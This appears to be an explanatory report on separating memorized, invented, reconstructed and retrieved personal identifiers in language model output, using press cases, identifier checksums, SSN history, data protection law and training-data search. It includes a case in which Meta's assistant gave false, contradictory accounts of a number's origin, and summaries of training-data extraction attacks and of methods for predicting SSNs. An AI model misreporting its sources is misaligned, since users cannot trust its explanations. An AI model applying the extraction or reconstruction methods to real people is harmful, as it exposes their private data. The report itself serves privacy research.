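# Telling memorized real identifiers from invented ones in the output of language models

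## The four ways an identifier can reach a model's output

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on a huge body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Their output sometimes contains identifiers. An identifier is a string in a fixed format that points to one person, account or device, such as a phone number, an email address, a national identity number, a card number or an access key that a program uses to log in to an online service. Sometimes the model learned the string from its training data, and sometimes it generated a new one that fits the format. An invented string can still belong to somebody. Anyone deciding whether a model leaks personal data needs to know which happened, but the two kinds of string look alike.

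A Spanish case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out how an identifier reached a model's output. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA*, reports that in August a customer of an online pharmacy wrote on WhatsApp to an engineer, demanding her money back. The engineer, who gave only his first name, Fernando, had nothing to do with any pharmacy. The woman apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's contact. Fernando counted at least eight messages and calls between August and October, including enquiries about a laser treatment, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and car cleaning. Where he could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number, next to some text in Cyrillic, to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

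The newspaper *El País*, which broke the story on 20 November, collected two main explanations. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a company, so an old commercial listing may have ended up in the training data. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds a commercial source plausible. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia and the University of Cambridge, suggested instead that the models may have generated the number without drawing on any listing. He pointed out that models do not produce digits perfectly at random, so some combinations come up more often than others. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google also mentioned a possible hallucination, the usual word for false output that a model presents as fact.

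Neither account fits the case well. A single old listing would tie the number to one trade, but Fernando's callers wanted at least six. Invention would explain the variety, since any question about a phone number might trigger it, but models from two companies would have had to invent the same nine digits. Only one of the contacts points to ChatGPT, so that difficulty rests on a single episode. Repetition in a reported case is also less surprising than it looks because of a selection effect. Newspapers hear from people whose numbers keep coming up, not from those who get one puzzling call and forget it.

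A conventional web search for the number returned nothing, but that does not prove the model invented it. The page that carried the number may have disappeared after an AI company copied it. The number may also be in a PDF or directory that the search engine never indexed, or the engine may have removed the page at someone's request. Suppose, for illustration, that an old listing has a 50% chance of leaving no trace in a search today, while a number that never appeared online is certain to leave none. The empty search then only halves the odds that the number came from an old listing.

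### How a model writes a number

A model does not write a phone number in one go. It works in tokens, the pieces into which it splits text, and a token may be a word, part of a word, a single digit or a group of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far in the conversation. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole string *s* made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, after a prompt *c*, is the product of the steps:

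P(s | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

These products get very small, so people usually work with the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities at each step. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the string.

A Spanish mobile number has nine digits and starts with 6 or 7. If a model writes one digit per token and always begins with 6, eight digits remain. If all ten digits were equally likely at each position, any particular number would have a probability of one in 100 million. If the model had learned one number so well that each correct digit had a probability of 0.9, it would produce that number 43% of the time. In an intermediate case, one digit at each position might have a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The number formed by those digits would have a probability of about one in 15,000 and would appear about 66 times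 in a million requests, even if no training document contained it. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that Hernández-Orallo's explanation needs only a modest bias.

The output also depends on how the software picks each token. Under greedy decoding it takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Under random sampling it draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. Most chatbots sample, usually with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. In the example, if the nine other digits share the remaining 0.7 equally, a temperature of 0.5 raises the favourite digit's probability from 0.3 to about 0.62. The favourite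 number then appears once in 44 runs instead of once in 15,000, and under greedy decoding it appears every time.

An evaluator who asks the same question ten times and gets the same phone number each time learns very little without knowing the decoding settings.

### Recalled, invented, reconstructed, retrieved

A model produces a *recalled*, or *memorized*, identifier because it learned that particular string in training. It produces an *invented* one from the general pattern of the format, without having learned that string. It works out a *reconstructed* one from clues in the prompt or from a naming rule. For example, a model that has seen a person's name and employer can write first.last@company without having seen the address, and it will often be right.

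A *retrieved* identifier is one that the system copies at the time of answering, from a web search, a document or the conversation itself. A chatbot is a model with other software around it, often including a search tool. Text that the tool finds goes into the prompt, where the model can copy it. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the journalist Matt Novak describes what looks like a clear example. He asked several chatbots for his phone number, and ChatGPT gave a real one that he had used for many years but no longer has. The number appeared to come from a PDF of a public records request that he had sent to a US agency in 2016. ChatGPT also gave his old address, which was in the same document.

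Recall and retrieval are easy to confuse, and the coverage of Fernando's case confuses them. According to the summary in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), Petrini thinks the assistants may be retrieving numbers that certain web pages associate with businesses. Radar Digital reports her saying that the number may have ended up in the data that the systems use. Taking down a web page could end the calls if the assistants are retrieving the number from it, but would not change an already trained model if the number was in its training data.

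A string can also have a mixed origin. A model may have learned how a company's numbers begin and fill in the rest from the general pattern. The result counts as invented under the definitions above, because the model never learned the full string, but a test of only the first few digits will indicate recall.

### Where a string came from and whether it belongs to someone

An identifier is *assigned* if it is or was issued to a real person or organization. Whether it is assigned is a separate question from its origin, but reports of wrong numbers often confuse the two. Cuthbertson (2026), in *‘AI gave me your number’*, quotes a Reddit user whose phone rang for over a month with strangers looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith, who all said they got the number from Google's AI. The user called it a "massive privacy violation and data leak". The calls prove that the number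 is assigned, but not that anything leaked. A spokesperson for ClearNym, a company that sells data removal, blamed years of trade in personal data feeding into training sets, but acknowledged in the same statement that the numbers come back as "accurate copies or even fabrications".

The word "hallucination" does not help much here because it describes a false statement regardless of where its parts came from. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, classifies Fernando's case as a hallucination, but the mechanism he describes starts with the number entering the training data from an old advertisement or directory. Under that mechanism, the model recalls the number and attaches it to the wrong business.

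Every origin can go with either kind of string, assigned or unassigned:

| Origin | Assigned | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | A shop's old number, learned from a business directory, which now belongs to a private person | A placeholder such as the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programming guides repeat |
| Invented | A mobile number made up for a locksmith that rings on a stranger's phone | A number in the right format from a block that no operator has put into service |
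| Reconstructed | first.last@company, for an employee who does have that address | The same pattern for a company that uses initials, so that no such mailbox exists |
| Retrieved | Novak's former number, apparently copied from a PDF | A dummy number copied from a sample form that the user uploaded |

Two of these cells, placeholders and invented numbers that reach real people, cause most of the mistakes. A placeholder is a dummy identifier used in examples and tests, and models memorize placeholders well because they appear in so many documents. A check that measures only how strongly a model has memorized a string will therefore flag the test card number, although it exposes nobody. The same check can miss an invented phone number that reaches a real person, because the number may not appear in the training data at all. How often an invented number reaches someone depends on how much of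 the range the issuer has assigned.

Fernando's number belongs in the left-hand column, and the dispute is about which row.

### A real number under the wrong name

Identifiers usually appear with a name, and a real identifier can be linked to the wrong person. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number for Matt Novak in California, it incorrectly gave him a real number belonging to a different Matt Novak, in the Los Angeles area.

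A false link can arise by any of the four routes. A model may have learned a number and a business name from separate documents and joined them, or a search tool may have found a different business with the same name. Scammers also create false links on purpose. Rueda quotes Petrini on cases where Google's AI summaries showed false customer service numbers that scammers had placed online. Cuthbertson describes research by the security firm Aurascape, which found such numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, next to phrases like "official British Airways reservations number". A planted number may reach an answer through live search, or through training if a crawler has collected the page.

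An evaluator therefore has to record the name a model attaches to an identifier as well as the identifier itself. If a model attaches a memorized phone number to the wrong person, a search of the training data will find the number alone but not the name and number together. A wrong name can also harm the people involved. Fernando's number became linked to businesses he had never heard of, and the woman who asked about the laser treatment sent a stranger details of her health, along with her name and photograph.

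### Why the model's own account is not evidence

A chatbot may give conflicting answers when asked where a suspicious number came from. Robert Booth reported one such case in *The Guardian* in June 2025. While waiting for an overdue train, a man in the north of England asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the customer service number of the operator, TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the mobile number of a private individual in Oxfordshire who had no connection with the railway. When he pressed it to explain, it said at different points that the number was fictional and belonged to nobody, that it might have come from a database by mistake, and that it had generated digits in the format of a UK mobile number without using any database.

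In this report's terms, the assistant claimed both invention and something like retrieval, and at least one of those claims was false. Its claim that the number belonged to nobody was certainly false. Such false claims arise because a model produces an explanation the same way it produces a phone number, one token at a time, as a likely continuation of the conversation. It has no record of which training documents shaped an earlier answer. If a user suggests that the number came from a database, the model is likely to apologize for taking it from one, and if the user objects to that, the model is likely to retract that explanation.

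Meta's statement was more useful, because it contained claims that outsiders could check. The company said that it does not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations. It also said that the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the train company's customer service number. These last two details support different explanations, and they are not enough to decide between them. A number that is public may have been in the training data, which would allow recall. The shared opening digits suggest that the model had learned the start of the right number and filled in the rest, in which case the match with a real subscriber was a coincidence.

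If a chatbot's software logged that the model ran a search and opened a page, and the number is on that page, retrieval is by far the best explanation. The evaluator still has to check the page, because a model can cite a source that does not contain what it wrote.

### The phone number reports of May 2026

Wrong numbers from chatbots drew wider attention in May 2026, when Eileen Guo wrote about them in *MIT Technology Review*. According to Novak's summary, her article includes a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, reports that Guo also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information.

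Novak writes that such worries rest on the assumption that the numbers are in the training data. His own test points at least as much to live search, since the number ChatGPT gave him seems to have come from one obscure PDF. The Reddit case is also unclear, because the user blamed both Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Those summaries draw on web pages found at the time of the search. Google told Cuthbertson about safeguards that keep personal content out of "Search AI features" but did not say where the number had come from.

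Refusals are also hard to interpret. In Novak's test, Grok, Claude and Perplexity would not give his phone number. Gemini also refused and suggested his email addresses, but when he entered a number he hands out freely and asked whose it was, it named him correctly. A refusal shows that training or a filter stopped the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have produced the number, and asking whose number it is may get a different result.

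### What an evaluator can get at

How far anyone can go in separating the four origins depends on access, of which there are four levels.

An evaluator with access to *outputs only* types prompts and reads answers, as any customer does. They can check the format, vary the prompt and ask the same thing many times. If the product has a switch for web search, turning it off removes one source of retrieval. Fernando had less access because he was working from screenshots of other people's conversations.

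*Log-probabilities* let the evaluator see how likely a string was and compare it with others the model might have written. If the model assigns one number a million times the probability of its neighbours, that needs an explanation, but a single printed answer would not reveal the difference. Some commercial services return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each step, or not at all.

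An evaluator who has the *weights*, the numerical values that make up the trained model, can run the model on a private machine. This setup has no hidden search tool or filter, and the evaluator knows the decoding rule. The evaluator can also compute the log-probability of any string and examine the model's internal activity as it generates text.

An evaluator who has the *training data* can search it for the exact string. Finding it gives a verified match, which shows that the model could have learned the number, but not that it did. These levels of access are not strictly ordered, since someone may have a model's training data without its weights, or the reverse. Outsiders have neither for Gemini and ChatGPT, so only Google and OpenAI could search the training data for Fernando's number.

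## What the format and the issuer of an identifier can show

The easiest tests require only the string, not the model or its training data. An evaluator can check the string against the rules of its format and can sometimes ask the organization that issues such identifiers. These checks mostly provide evidence about whether the string is assigned, and much less about where the model got it, unless the identifier is very long.

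### Check digits

Many identifiers contain a check digit, which the issuer computes from the other digits to catch typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit, moving left from the one next to the final check digit, and subtracts 9 from any two-digit result. It then adds these results to the digits that were not doubled, including the check digit. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

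Payment companies publish test card numbers for programmers. A common one in Mastercard's format is 5555 5555 5555 4444:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 4 4 4 4 |
| After doubling | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 8 4 8 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The total is 60, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. Changing any one digit breaks the check, because each of the ten possible digits in a given position gives the total a different last digit. The Luhn check also detects a swap of two neighbouring digits, except when the digits are 0 and 9.

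A 16-digit card number that fails the checksum cannot be an exact copy of a real one, but the model may have learned a real number and got a digit wrong. For each of the 16 positions, exactly one replacement digit would make the number pass, so if a single digit is wrong, the real number is one of 16 candidates. An evaluator who dismisses every failing number as invented may therefore miss a nearly complete leak.

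Passing the check-digit test is weak evidence that a model copied a card number from its training data. Whatever the first 15 digits are, one of the ten possible last digits passes, so one random string in ten passes. If the model picks the last digit of an invented number at random, a pass multiplies the odds of a correct copy by ten. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the number is a copy rises to about 1 in 100.

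Passing the Luhn check multiplies the odds that a card number is real by ten only if the model's invented numbers pass one time in ten, as they would by chance. They may pass more often, because programming sites are full of Luhn code and valid test numbers, and a chatbot that can run code can compute the last digit. The evaluator can find out by asking for 1,000 made-up card numbers and counting the passes. Random last digits would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 9 or 10. If 300 pass, the model is either applying the rule some of the time or copying valid numbers, and either way a pass multiplies the odds by less than ten.

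Spain's national identity number, the DNI, has eight digits and a check letter. The remainder when the eight-digit number is divided by 23 gives the letter's position, counting from zero, in the sequence TRWAGMYFPDXBNJZSQVHLCKE. For 12345678 the remainder is 14, which gives Z, so 12345678Z is a valid number and an obvious choice for a sample form. A letter picked at random from the 23 has a 1 in 23 chance of being correct, so only 100 million of the 2.3 billion possible combinations of eight digits and a letter are valid.

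An invented Chinese identity number can fail in more ways. The 18-character number consists of a six-digit region code, an eight-digit birth date, a three-digit serial number and a check character, so an impossible date such as 31 February shows that the number was invented. But anyone who knows a person's region code and birth date has the first 14 characters. Only 1,000 serial numbers remain, and a model that has learned the check rule can fill in the last character.

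### The US Social Security number

The US Social Security number has nine digits and no check digit. The Social Security Administration rules out only numbers that begin with 9, 000 or 666, have 00 in the fourth and fifth positions, or end in 0000. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999 possible numbers, or about 889 million.

More than half of the Social Security numbers that obey the format rules have already been assigned. Nguyen (2023), in *Will we ever run out of Social Security numbers?*, reports that the Social Security Administration had assigned about 531 million by March 2023 and had about 358 million left, so a random number that obeyed the rules had a 60% chance of being assigned. According to the agency's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2024* (2024), it issued 6.0 million numbers in 2022 and 6.9 million in 2023. If it has kept up roughly that pace, the share is now about 62%. The chance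 of matching a living person's number is lower, because the count includes dead people, whose numbers the agency does not reuse.

Assigned Social Security numbers are not spread evenly because of how the agency used to issue them. Kestenbaum (2012), in *Consequences of Social Security Number Randomization*, describes the old system from inside the agency. The first three digits, the area number, stood for a state. Maryland, for example, had 212 to 220. The next two, the group number, were used in a fixed order, so they showed roughly when the agency had issued the number. The agency also published the latest group number for each area, so an employer could spot a fake if its group had not been issued yet.

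On 25 June 2011 the agency began assigning numbers at random, which ended that check for new numbers. By then it had assigned about 466 million, and 423 million remained, including every number beginning with 8. It had assigned about 65 million more by March 2023. If it drew them evenly from the remaining numbers, a valid-looking number beginning with 8 had about a 15% chance of having been assigned by then, against 65% for one beginning with another digit. An evaluator estimating how many invented numbers belong to real people therefore needs to account for their first digits.

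The old system also made numbers predictable. In *Predicting Social Security Numbers from Public Data* (2009), Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross used a person's birth date and state of residence to estimate their number. According to Kestenbaum's summary, they applied the system's regularities to the agency's public file of dead people's numbers and could often place the person's number within a fairly narrow interval. From 1987, parents could apply for a number when they registered a birth, so babies born in the same state at about the same time got numbers close together. Two-thirds of twins born in 2010 received consecutive numbers, compared with 14% of 4,449 pairs of twin veterans of the Second World War, who had applied later in life.

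In *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, the Social Security Administration says randomization makes it harder to reconstruct a number from public information. Numbers issued before the change stayed the same, however, and most American adults have one. A model given a person's birth date and state could in principle come close to such a number without having memorized it. If it gives a Marylander a number beginning with 215, which is a Maryland code, the match isn't evidence that it memorized the number, because lists of state codes are easy to find online.

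### How many matches chance would produce

Suppose a model writes *n* strings in some format, and an evaluator compares them with a list of *K* different real identifiers. The candidate space contains *N* strings. If the model invents its strings uniformly, meaning that every string in the candidate space is equally likely, each output has a probability of *K*/*N* of being on the list. Adding up these probabilities over all *n* outputs gives the expected number of coincidental matches:

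expected coincidental matches = n × K / N

The result depends heavily on the format. A Google API key, which a program uses to call Google's services, consists of the letters AIza followed by 35 characters, each from an alphabet of 64, so there are 64³⁵ possible keys, or about 1.6 × 10⁶³. The table assumes 1,000 invented strings in each case, and all the lists except the first are hypothetical.

| Format | Real list | Expected coincidental matches |
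|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | All 531 million assigned by March 2023 | 597 |
| Social Security number | A leaked file with 1 million numbers | 1.1 |
| Social Security number | A company's 10,000 customers | 0.01 |
| Google API key | 10 billion keys | 6 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

About one match with the leaked file is expected by chance, so a single match is not evidence of memorization. One match with the list of customers would happen by chance in about 1% of such tests, so it should be investigated further. A matching Google key cannot be a coincidence. The model must have copied it, either from its training data or from something it read while answering.

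Suppose that 60 million of the 200 million nine-digit numbers beginning with 6 or 7 are in service in Spain. If a model invents mobile numbers by picking uniformly at random from this range, three in ten will reach a line, so one stray call to Fernando would need no special explanation. But the chance that the next invented number is his again is one in 200 million, so random numbers in the right format cannot account for eight contacts.

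The calculation is weak because it assumes that models generate digits uniformly, and real models do not. The general version replaces *K*/*N* with the sum of the model's probabilities of inventing each string on the list. If the model tends to use openings that are common on the list, there will be more coincidences than the simple formula predicts. Suppose the million people in the leaked file all have Maryland numbers, and the prompt mentions Maryland, so the model always starts with one of the state's nine area numbers. The candidate space shrinks from 889 million to 8.9 million, and the expected number of matches rises from 1.1 to 112. An evaluator who used the full space would mistake those 112 coincidences for a serious leak. This problem matters most when the list comes from the model's training data, because training on the same documents shaped which digits the model produces.

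### Placeholders

Placeholders usually pass the format checks, since people design them to look right, so an evaluator has to set them aside before counting anything.

The best-known Social Security placeholder began as a real number. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer in New York state put a sample card in its wallets, printed with a company secretary's number, 078-05-1120. Woolworth sold the wallets, and thousands of buyers used the number as their own. *Social Security Numbers*, a history page from the Social Security Administration, calls it "the most misused Social Security number in history". The number follows all the format rules and counts as assigned, because the agency once issued it to a person. But the agency cancelled it long ago, and a model that writes it today reveals nothing that isn't already in many articles.

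Some phone numbers are reserved for fiction. In North America these are 555-0100 to 555-0199 within an area code. Other 555 numbers are not covered, so a filter that treats every 555 number as a dummy is too broad. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, reserves mobile numbers 07700 900000 to 07700 900999 for film and television. Test card numbers are designed to pass the Luhn check because programmers need them to pass the same check as real cards. Amazon's documentation for its cloud services uses the access key AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, which has the right length and prefix but ends in "EXAMPLE".

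Anonymizing training data also creates placeholders. FineWeb is a very large collection of web text that the AI company Hugging Face published in 2024 for training language models. Hugging Face replaced email addresses in the text with email@example.com or firstname.lastname@example.org, and replaced each public IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the internet, with one of six substitutes. These few strings appear many times in FineWeb, so a model trained on it should assign them a very high probability.

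FineWeb's substitute email addresses are safer than its substitute IP addresses. The domains example.com and example.org are reserved for use in examples, and mail to them reaches nobody. The six IP addresses are ordinary public ones that Hugging Face generated at random. It checked only that they did not respond at the time, so someone may be using them now. Hugging Face did not replace phone numbers, because a pattern search for them flagged too many other strings of digits. A model trained on this corpus could therefore reproduce a real phone number even if it produces only dummy email addresses.

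No list of placeholders is complete, since anyone who writes a manual can make up a new one.

### Asking the issuer or the owner

An issuer knows which identifiers it has assigned, but usually answers only narrow questions about them. The Social Security Administration, for example, lets banks and similar companies check whether a name, birth date and number belong together, if the person concerned consents. A match shows that the number is assigned and that the model attached it to the right person. But if a model writes a number without a name, a company can't use the service because it doesn't know whose consent to request.

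A "no" is harder to interpret, because a small error in the name can cause it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) audited the separate systems that the agency uses to match data from bodies such as prisons and state agencies with its own records. Over five years, four of these systems failed to match 1.3 billion of 13.9 billion transactions, or 9%. The rate ranged from 2% in one system to 13% in another. The auditors selected 30 unmatched reports by judgment and found that the agency could have matched all of them if its systems had allowed for minor differences in names. In one, the record had a compound surname and the report gave only part of it. Because the sample was not random, it cannot show how many of the 1.3 billion failures were avoidable, but these cases show that an assigned number can fail to match. A real number will also fail to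 match if a model attaches it to the wrong person.

A commercial lookup service can often show whether a mobile phone number is live and which network carries it, but normally not how long the present holder has had it. The number may have been disconnected or reassigned since a crawler copied the page that listed it. The US Federal Communications Commission keeps a database that callers can use to check whether a number was permanently disconnected after a given date.

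For Fernando's number, the Spanish operator's records could show whether a company held it before 2021. If none did, the theory that the number came from an old commercial listing would be much less plausible. Even if one did, the theory would still need evidence that the listing was in the training data. Calling an unknown number is the most direct way to find out who has it, but it repeats the harm that the evaluator is trying to measure.

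Access keys allow the most decisive check, since a service will accept or reject a key within seconds. An accepted key is assigned and still works, and the model must have copied it from somewhere, because a model could not produce a long random key by chance. A rejected key may be invented, or it may be a real one that its owner has revoked. Testing a stranger's key may be illegal, even if the request is harmless.

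### Keys from code completion tools

Many programmers paste access keys into their source code, though they are not supposed to, and some of that code ends up public on GitHub. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether code completion tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, would reproduce such keys. They took code files from GitHub that contained keys, removed the keys and had the tools fill the gaps. They used 900 prompts, covering 18 types of key, on six tools.

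GitHub Copilot returned 8,127 suggestions. The researchers discarded those with the wrong format or length and those that looked like placeholders, which left 2,702 plausible keys. They searched GitHub for these keys and found 200 of them.

Counting every key that passed the format check would have suggested a leak more than 13 times as large as the one the search confirmed. The 200 matching keys are too long to have matched by coincidence, so recall is the only reasonable explanation unless the same key appeared elsewhere in the prompt. Copilot probably invented many of the other 2,502, but some may come from code that its owners have since deleted or made private, so 200 is the minimum number of recalled keys.

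For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tested only keys that gave no access to anything sensitive. Two of them worked, but both were example keys from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company, and exposed no customer. Because the researchers did not try the more sensitive keys, it is unknown whether any of those still worked.

### Whether an invented number is personal data

If Gemini did invent Fernando's number, it is unclear whether data protection law covers it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. An unassigned number relates to nobody, and a company's switchboard number does not normally relate to a natural person. Fernando's number reaches his own phone, but Gemini presented it as a pharmacy's.

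The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, addressed a closely related question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion interprets "any information" in the GDPR's definition of personal data broadly, and says that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from a model. Information therefore does not fall outside the law merely because it is wrong or was inferred from patterns.

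The EDPB's opinion addresses when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood of getting personal data out of the model must be insignificant, but the test covers only people whose data went into training. An invented number that reaches someone else therefore does not count against the model's anonymity, although it may still be personal data about that person.

One of the Board's conditions is that no output relates to people who were in the training data. A model that invents enough phone numbers will eventually produce one that belongs to someone whose name or photograph was on a web page in the corpus. Read literally, the condition then fails even though nothing has leaked, which the Board is unlikely to have intended.

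Much depends on what "relating to" means. Fernando has the stronger argument here, though Google could argue that a random string of digits, offered as a shop's number, contains no information about him. In a 2017 judgment about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. In this case, the effect was that strangers repeatedly messaged and called him. Google could also say that it cannot know whose number it is. The same court gave that argument some support in September 2025, when it accepted that data stripped of names may be personal for one organization and not for another. But Fernando's phone operator knows who he is, and anyone who rings the number can ask him.

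No European decision appears to have settled the point. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered his children. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The complaint concerns invented content, but ChatGPT's answer identified Holmen by name, whereas Fernando is linked to the output only by the number. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum reports in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

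A private person's working number is probably personal data once an assistant gives it out, whether the model recalled it or invented it. The origin matters more for the remedy. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb objects that AI companies cannot just hide false information from users while still processing it internally. That objection has force if the number is in the training data, because filtering the answers would leave it in the model. If the model invented the number, the company has no stored record to correct or erase, and may only be able to block the number in the output.

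## Searching the training data for the identifier

A company that has kept its training data can search it for an identifier that the model produced. This is the most direct test of where the identifier came from, and for a long random key the result is nearly conclusive. The result is less certain for a phone number, because the data may contain the number in a different format, or may contain so many numbers that an invented one matches by chance.

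### From an output to a verified match

The evaluator extracts every string in the model's output that has the right format and converts different spellings of the same identifier to one form. They then look up each string in an index of the training data and count the distinct ones that appear there, which are the verified matches.

Most people use regular expressions for the first step, which are patterns such as "three digits, an optional hyphen, three digits, an optional hyphen, four digits". Such patterns also match part numbers and timestamps, so Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, added rules to exclude false matches. Their detector drops a candidate phone number if its area code does not exist, if a word such as "isbn", "patent" or "serial" comes shortly before it, or if it is on a list of known dummies. The list includes 2147483647,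 the largest value a common integer type can hold, which looks like a Dallas phone number. The researchers ran the detector on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text published in 2020 for training language models, and checked a sample by hand. Only about 30% of the phone numbers it found were real. For the best earlier detector of this kind, the figure was close to zero.

The same identifier can be written in several formats. The British number 07700 900123, from the range reserved for fiction, can also appear as 07700900123 or +44 7700 900123. An evaluator can extract every phone number from the corpus, reduce those numbers and the model's to bare digits, and compare them. This is thorough but requires processing the whole corpus. Looking up each likely format in an existing index takes less computation but misses any format the evaluator did not think of.

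The index is necessary because nobody can read through trillions of tokens for each query. Many search tools use a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in dictionary order. For the text 612613 the order is:

| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12613 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 5 |
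| 3 | 2613 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 612613 | 1 |
| 6 | 613 | 4 |

Suffixes that begin with the same characters are next to each other in the list. To count the occurrences of 61, the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it. These are at ranks 5 and 6, so 61 occurs twice. The program finds each end of the block by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining list and discarding half, which takes about 41 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts a string in a corpus of that size in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

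Infini-gram stores text as tokens rather than characters. According to its *API Endpoint* page, a query matches only where the token boundaries agree, so a search for "a" counts the token for "a" after a space and not every letter a. A search for a phone number may therefore miss a copy that follows an opening bracket or a plus sign. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching the raw characters. Its index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas earlier indexes were several times larger than the text. The public version covers the Pile and seven crawls from 2025 by Common Crawl, an organization that archives web pages. According to Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page, searches are case-sensitive, so an email address needs several queries to cover different capitalizations.

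Searching by character can produce false matches, because the digits of a phone number can also appear inside a longer order number or serial number. Suppose the order and serial numbers in a corpus contain 10 billion places where nine digits appear in a row, and the digits are random. Any given nine-digit phone number would then appear there about ten times by chance. The evaluator therefore has to read the matching passages, not just count them.

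A more convenient tool exists for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes about 4.5 seconds to highlight the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The system is not designed for identifiers. A highlighted part cannot contain a full stop except at its end, which can break up an email address. The system also shows only the rarest matches, about 23 for a 450-token answer, to keep the screen readable. A phone number without a highlight may still be in the data, so the evaluator should query the index directly.

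Looking up a phone number through a public search service sends the number to that service. An evaluator with enough disk space can keep the search private by downloading Xu and colleagues' indexes.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figures from this kind of search. The researchers studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Because OpenAI does not publish its training data, they merged four large public collections, including the Pile, into nine terabytes of text as a stand-in. They then used regular expressions and a language model to find anything that looked like personal information in 15,000 outputs, and searched the stand-in for each piece.

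Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs. Among the outputs with apparent personal information, 85.8% contained real instances. That works out to about 2,950 outputs with apparent personal information, of which the search confirmed about 2,540.

These figures cover phone numbers, email addresses, names, birth dates, physical addresses, social media handles and web addresses. They also rest on a looser match than the study's main results. Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens also appeared in the corpus. They had compared new news articles with an older training corpus and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe. A phone number or a name is much shorter than 50 tokens, and a common name will appear somewhere in nine terabytes of web text whether or not the model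 learned it there.

### Enron emails and seven open models

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) got very different results in a more recent study, *On the Privacy of LLMs*, which tested seven open models trained on the Pile. The Pile contains emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. As their list of real identifiers, the researchers used 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur both in the original emails and in the Pile's version of them. They ignored capitalization in email addresses and compared phone numbers by their ten digits.

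Each model received three kinds of prompt: an email header with blank fields, a sentence that invites contact details, or the opening words of a real training email. Each run used 5,000 prompts and was repeated three times with different random draws, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs.

When prompted with the sentences that invite contact details, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote on average 1,632 distinct strings per run that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were on the Enron list. It also wrote 939 distinct phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list. An evaluator who counted every well-formed string as a leak would have overstated the number of verified leaks about sixtyfold.

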